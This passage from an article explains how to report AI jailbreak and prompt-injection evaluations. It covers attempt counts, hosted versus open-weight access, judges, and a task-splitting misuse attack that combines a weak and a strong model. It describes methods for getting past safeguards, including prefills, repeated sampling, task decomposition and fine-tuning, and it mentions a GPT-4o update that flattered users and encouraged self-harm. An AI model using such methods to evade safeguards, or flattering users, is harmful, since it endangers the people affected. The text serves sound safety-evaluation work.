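- The exact model version, the host and the dates of the test. For a downloaded model, this includes the source and hash of the file, the numerical precision, the chat template and the sampling settings.
- Which requests the testers used, what counted as success, who or what judged it, and whether the rate is a share of attempts or of requests.

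The last item includes whether the requests were harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one widely used set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can answer without failing a safety test.

Testers should state separately what access an attacker could have and what access the test used, because a failed attack is evidence only about the methods tested.

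An evaluation can even name the wrong model. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined outputs a researcher had attributed to Claude Fable 5 and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them. Saving each request along with the model identifier returned would help settle such disputes.

### Comparisons that mislead

A common error is to compare a hosted product, filters included, with an open-weight model that has none. On the graphical interface, safeguards lowered the rate for Opus 4.6 by 21.5 percentage points after 200 tries, with the model unchanged. Some of the gap between a hosted product and bare weights may also come from the filters. To find out which model has the better safety training, testers need to remove the filters from both. A company choosing between two services needs to test each model with the filters it would have in use. Comparing the filtered product with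 the bare weights shows what a person seeking forbidden output could get from each, but it can't show which model has the better safety training.

Another error is to test an open-weight model only through a company's API and then call the release safe. People who download the model face none of the host's limits. Kimi-K2-Thinking, for example, could pass such a test if the host blocked prefills, even though prefills worked on most requests when Struppek and colleagues used them. Tse and colleagues argue more generally that tests of inputs and outputs show only a lower limit on how badly a model can behave, and they want testers to also simulate changes to the weights.

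Results for hosted models also go out of date. The 2025 tests of the Context Compliance Attack apply to the models and interfaces available then, and Anthropic has since tightened its API. An old failure rate may now be too high, or too low if the provider has added tools or loosened a filter. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to give the approximate version and the date of each run, so that readers at least know when not to assume the same behaviour. They also suggest recording when and where any weights were downloaded and keeping a copy, because the online version may change or disappear even though the downloaded weights stay fixed.

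The last error is to compare the best of many tries with a single try. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a well-known case in which one attack scored 89 per cent and another 31 per cent on the same Llama 2 model, but the first had 392 tries at each request and the second had one final reply. They then sent unaltered requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness set high, and got at least one success on 83 per cent of the requests. In an earlier comparison, the best of 17 specialised attacks had scored 88 per cent on that model. The judges differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but repetition alone may account for much of the specialised attacks' apparent success.

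The ranking of two attacks on the Vicuna model reversed when Nguyen and colleagues changed the number of replies each attack was allowed. An attack that rewrites the request succeeded 64 per cent of the time with up to 25 replies, while a storytelling attack with one reply succeeded 32 per cent of the time. When each had up to five replies, the storytelling attack succeeded 66 per cent of the time and the rewriting attack 16 per cent. The lower limit also gave the rewriting attack fewer starting points, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. An evaluation should allow every attack the same number of replies and include unaltered requests with that number as a baseline, as Struppek and colleagues did.

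### Two evaluations filled in

The next table applies the list to the Opus 4.6 test on a graphical interface and to an experiment in which Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly sent Llama 2 the same plain requests.

| What to state | Claude Opus 4.6, hosted | Llama 2 7B, open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A stranger who plants text where someone else's agent will read it | The person who runs the model and wants forbidden answers |
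| Context the attacker can write | Content that reaches the agent while it works | All of it; the testers sent only the plain request |
| Start of reply, reasoning, special tokens | Closed to the attacker | Open, but unused |
| Weights and activations | Closed to the attacker | Open, but unused |
| Attempts | 1 and 200 | 100 for each of 50 requests |
| Filters and account controls | Results with and without safeguards | None |
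| Version, host and date | Opus 4.6 with extended thinking; system card of 5 February 2026 | Llama 2 7B Chat in Ollama, a program for running local models, at its default randomness; paper of October 2026 |
| Success | The attack gets through | A reply passes the judge; three judges compared |
| Result after all attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them | 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge |

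In the Opus test, Anthropic's safeguards reduced the danger from planted text in this kind of agent, but a persistent attacker still got through more than half the time. A company could reasonably decide not to let such an agent take irreversible actions unsupervised. The test does not show how Opus 4.6 would respond to a user who wants forbidden output, or what a thief could do with its weights. The result also does not apply to coding agents, where the attack success rate was zero.

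The rate also doesn't measure the chance that a deployed agent will suffer an attack, which depends on how often attackers try, how good they are and what the agent can reach. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* draws the same distinction for OpenAI's figures. Instructions planted in material that agents read succeeded on an average of 3.77 per cent of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, but this is a share of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

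The Llama 2 experiment shows that a single try can be misleading. In the main benchmark, which took one reply to each of 50 plain requests, none succeeded under any of the three judging methods. With 100 replies each, 25 of the 50 succeeded according to the Qwen3 judge. In an informal reading of the replies, an author put the figure at about 42 per cent, which suggests that the Qwen3 judge's 50 per cent was closer to the truth than the keyword search's 100 per cent. Anyone who downloads this model can therefore get harmful answers to a good share of such requests by asking repeatedly.

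A local operator could achieve at least this result, since they could also use prefills or edit the weights, so it offers no assurance about the other 25 requests. The result may also apply to a company that hosts the same weights, because the testers sent only what an ordinary customer could send. It would apply only if the host used similar sampling settings, had no effective filters and let customers repeat a request 100 times.

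The figures of 57.1 per cent and 50 per cent can't be meaningfully compared, because one describes strangers hijacking an agent and the other describes an operator getting answers to harmful questions. Comparing them would make Llama 2 look slightly safer than Opus 4.6.

### An attacker who has two models

An evaluation that covers one model at a time can miss an attacker who combines several. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker runs a weak open-weight model that will attempt anything and has an account with a strong hosted model that refuses harmful requests. The attacker splits a forbidden task into questions that look harmless, asks the hosted model each one in a separate conversation, and has the weak model assemble the answers.

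They measure how much the strong model adds, which they call misuse uplift. For a set of tasks T,

uplift(T) = success rate with the attack − success rate of the weak model alone.

This requires tasks that are too hard for the weak model and that the strong model refuses. Brown and colleagues generated 4,800 candidate questions. They kept a question if several strong and permissive models agreed on the answer, safety-trained models refused it, and weak models usually got it wrong. Only 50 biology questions remained, along with some on cybersecurity. The attacker could call the strong model 12 times for each task. The table gives success rates on the biology questions for four of the seven hosted models they tested.

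| Hosted model | Direct question | Best jailbreak | Splitting the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting the task made the largest difference on GPT-5, the model that best resisted the other methods. A tester who tried only direct questions and jailbreaks on GPT-5 would have judged it fairly safe, and one who tested only the weak model would have found it incapable. Those results would be accurate, but they wouldn't cover an attacker who uses the two models together.

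The questions were multiple-choice, so some correct answers were guesses, and choosing the right option is much easier than carrying out a dangerous project. The weak model's score is also low partly because the researchers discarded the questions it could answer. These are hosted models from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may behave differently. The threat model is still useful because it shows that releasing one company's weights can change the risk from another company's API.

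The assumed access also affects which defences a report should mention. A filter that examines one conversation at a time may miss an attack spread across several, because each conversation may contain only innocent questions. Brown and colleagues propose that providers look for patterns across all of a user's conversations, which works only if providers can link those conversations to a stable account. Testers measuring such a defence have to say whether the attacker could open new accounts.

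### What existing guidance asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, already requires part of this. At a minimum, a developer's report must name the capability each evaluation measures and the threat model it informs, including the type of actor, the route to misuse and the AI capabilities that would enable it. For full credit, the report must also justify why the evaluation suits that threat and note any major limitations. A report that gave only a success rate would not meet these requirements. But naming the type of actor is not enough, because a novice's control over the context differs greatly between a chat app and a downloaded model.

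Zhang surveyed the safety policies of 12 developers as of April 2026 and found that some described attackers in much more detail than others. Magic, which develops coding models, specified an attacker with three months, a million dollars for computing and the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate. Others wrote only of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described none. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not published such descriptions, although they have the least control over their models after release.

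Zhang proposes describing each attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Testers would then choose methods that fit the attacker. They might use prompt-based jailbreaks to simulate someone with basic skills, and add fine-tuning and systematic optimisation for an expert. The number of attempts should also depend on the profile, and Zhang asks whether five or 100 tries better reflect a given actor's time and money. Testers would fix these choices in advance, as medical researchers do with a trial's analysis plan, so that they couldn't pick the most convenient attacker after seeing the results.

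For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues call for audits with full access to the weights and internal states, and for tests that cover fine-tuning, editing, compression and merging with other models. Casper and colleagues note that most technical reports on leading open-weight models include no tests of this kind. To their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only such model whose developer had reported the results of hostile fine-tuning before release. They warn that without common tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that look good under ordinary evaluation.

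Governments have so far asked mainly for disclosure. Zhang cites California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to share their risk-management practices, and the EU's AI Act, which requires documentation. Zhang also notes that where governments have addressed weapons and cyber misuse, they have mostly not prescribed technical measures.

Companies are inconsistent even in how they report the number of attempts. VentureBeat compared what four companies had disclosed about prompt injection by mid-2026. Anthropic gave results for Opus 4.8 at several attempt counts, from one to 200. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and neither Google nor Meta showed how attack success rose with repeated attempts.

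### Whether to test the worst case

Critics of worst-case testing can fairly object that few people resemble the attacker it assumes. Most people who download a model never attack it, and many of those who want to misuse it couldn't fine-tune it. A developer that treats the results of an expert team with full access as the everyday risk may withhold a model that researchers, small companies and security teams would have used well. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing each release with existing tools and models, since one that only repeats cheap and available capabilities adds little risk, however badly it does in a worst-case test.

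The main reply is that a developer cannot recall published weights. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month and which OpenAI could not have withdrawn in the same way. A hosted provider can test against the attackers it expects and correct its mistakes as others appear, but a developer that publishes weights has to make one decision that holds against everyone who will ever have a copy, including people with better tools than exist today.

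Tse and colleagues divide attackers into four tiers, from ordinary users to well-resourced organisations, but once someone publishes a copy of a model without safeguards, ordinary users can benefit from the work of more skilled attackers. The worst case is also not always expensive, since many attackers in Zhang's lowest funding level (up to $1,000) could afford the fine-tuning attacks that Casper and colleagues describe.

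The objection is right about how to describe the results, because a worst-case success rate is not the probability of harm, and a developer who quotes it as one will mislead people. The reply is stronger for the decision to release, because a developer who was too cautious can still publish later, while one who underestimated the risk can't undo the release. The two approaches are compatible. Tse and colleagues ask testers to first measure what a capable attacker could get from the modified model, then compare it with what the same attacker could get without it.

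Even the most demanding test can miss an attack that someone finds later. Zhang quotes the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary committee that current tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

Developers can release a model in stages so that less depends on a single decision. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in a controlled setting, then opened wider access and an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Each stage gives attackers more access than the one before. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to repeat the affected tests whenever the form of release changes, so good results from the API stage can't replace tests of the weights.
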